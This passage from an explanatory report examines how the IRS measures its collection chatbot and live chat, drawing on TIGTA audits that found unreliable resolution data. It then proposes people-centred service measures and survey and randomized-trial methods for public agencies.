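Parker (2026), in *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations*, reports that researchers at the University at Albany have studied what chatbots change in practice for US state governments. At the federal level, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had not collected the evidence to show what its own tools change.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited the chat tools of the IRS unit that collects overdue tax. Its report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), describes a chatbot that has been running since December 2021, gives pre-written replies, and lets users move to a live chat with staff. The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing how well it worked, and neither tool had any performance measures. Officials credited the chatbot with reducing phone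 calls but had done no analysis to support this.

The data would have made such an analysis difficult. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, though the software allowed three. Some employees chose no outcome code for a chat, but others chose several, so the records for two years contained 22,628 more codes than chats.

According to these unreliable figures, 54% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 went unresolved. In about 137,000 cases the user left before an employee joined, in 127,000 the chat disconnected, and in 81,000 the employee told the user to phone instead. The IRS normally leaves out the first group, which would raise the resolved share from 46% to 58% even though those users got no help at all. Chats also counted as resolved when staff sent the user to another part of the IRS.

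TIGTA tested the chatbot in March 2025. The chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of 53 search terms, and some searches returned computer code. The Spanish version had no search box. Prepared paths through the menus worked much better, though 29 of 206 needed improvement. The IRS says it has since fixed the broken links and poor responses and has asked its supplier to add a Spanish search box. The auditors did not test the unit's voice bots, which can set up payment plans.

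When users left the collection unit's chatbot without going on to live chat, it asked whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would improve the service. Officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. But the IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the agency, that it already collects survey data on its chatbots and voice bots (*The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*). The two accounts may concern different chatbots. MeriTalk reports that 80% of respondents to IRS surveys found its chatbots unhelpful.

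The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations. Lia Colbert, who heads the division concerned, replied that the chat programme "now serves millions of taxpayers annually", according to Accounting Today's *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*. That figure measures use, and people may use a chatbot because they can't get through by phone.

Human service at the IRS is far from perfect, which matters when comparing it with automated help. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls that staff had answered and found poor service in 52. Fourteen callers got inaccurate information. Twenty-two calls dropped, ended too early or never reached the right person, including nine in which the employee had promised a transfer. All 52 calls would count as successes if the agency measured only whether calls were answered.

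CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* explains that the IRS's best-known phone measure, "level of service," excludes many phone lines, calls that went to automated responses, and callers who hung up before joining a queue. The measure stood at 73% on the main accounts lines, but the Taxpayer Advocate's report found that staff answered 59% of calls on those lines, 34% on compliance lines and 19% on the line for victims of identity theft, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The measure was therefore least informative about the people who had the most trouble getting through.

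The IRS replaced "level of service" in January 2026 and planned to add a broader measure by October that would cover calls, live chats and paper cases. The Taxpayer Advocate Service welcomed the plan but said the new measure had to capture whether the IRS had resolved the person's problem, not just whether the person had reached an employee or a bot.

### What an agency should publish

An agency could publish its containment rate with the following measures, which together would make it much harder to mistake an abandoned person for a satisfied one.

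| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Resolution | Share of people whose need the agency met, shown separately for those who used only the assistant and those who reached staff |
| Full wait | Time from the first request for a human to the conversation, including callbacks, with the median and the slowest tenth |
| Unanswered requests | Share of people who asked for a human and had not reached one by the end of the next working day |
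| Repeat contacts | Share of people who contact the agency again about the same matter within a week |
| Accuracy | Specialists' scores for the assistant's and the staff's answers to the same test questions |
| Lost benefits | Procedural denials of people who had tried to contact the agency before their deadline |

Most of these measures count people instead of calls. A count of calls would record someone who rings five times and gets through once as four failures and a success, but it wouldn't show whether she had her interview in time, which is what matters. The agency should also break the figures down by language and type of enquiry, because a good average could hide a problem that affects only some people, such as a Spanish chatbot without a search box. If it changes a definition, it should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year.

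Resolution is the hardest to measure because the people the system failed are the least likely to fill in a survey. An agency should draw a random sample from all contacts, including hang-ups, busy signals, cancelled callbacks and chats that ended with the assistant, and follow up a few days later. With a sample of 400, the estimated resolution rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points if everyone replied. The agency should ask something concrete, such as "Have you had your interview?", which will produce a more useful answer than "Were you satisfied?"

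Not everyone will reply to the survey. If 60% do and half of them say the agency met their need, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on whether the agency met the needs of the rest. The agency can narrow this range with its own records, which show whether Ana completed her renewal and whether she rang again, even if she ignores the survey.

The agency also needs a way to reach people whose calls end abruptly. The Taxpayer Advocate Service proposed asking callers at the start whether they would answer a survey and how to contact them, so that those cut off could still take part. The IRS did not adopt the Service's recommendation to track the causes of dropped calls, saying it lacked the technology. An anonymous chatbot could ask users the same questions and let them decline.

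To measure what the assistant contributes, an agency could randomly choose half of callers to be offered the assistant first and send the other half straight to the staff queue. Callers offered the assistant could still press a key to reach staff. The agency could then compare how many people in each half got what they needed and how much staff time each half used. This comparison was not possible in NAV's study because the icon disappeared for everyone at once.

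Follow-up should also come soon enough to help the person who answers. If Ana says she never got through and still has a day left, the employee who contacts her should be able to interview her immediately.
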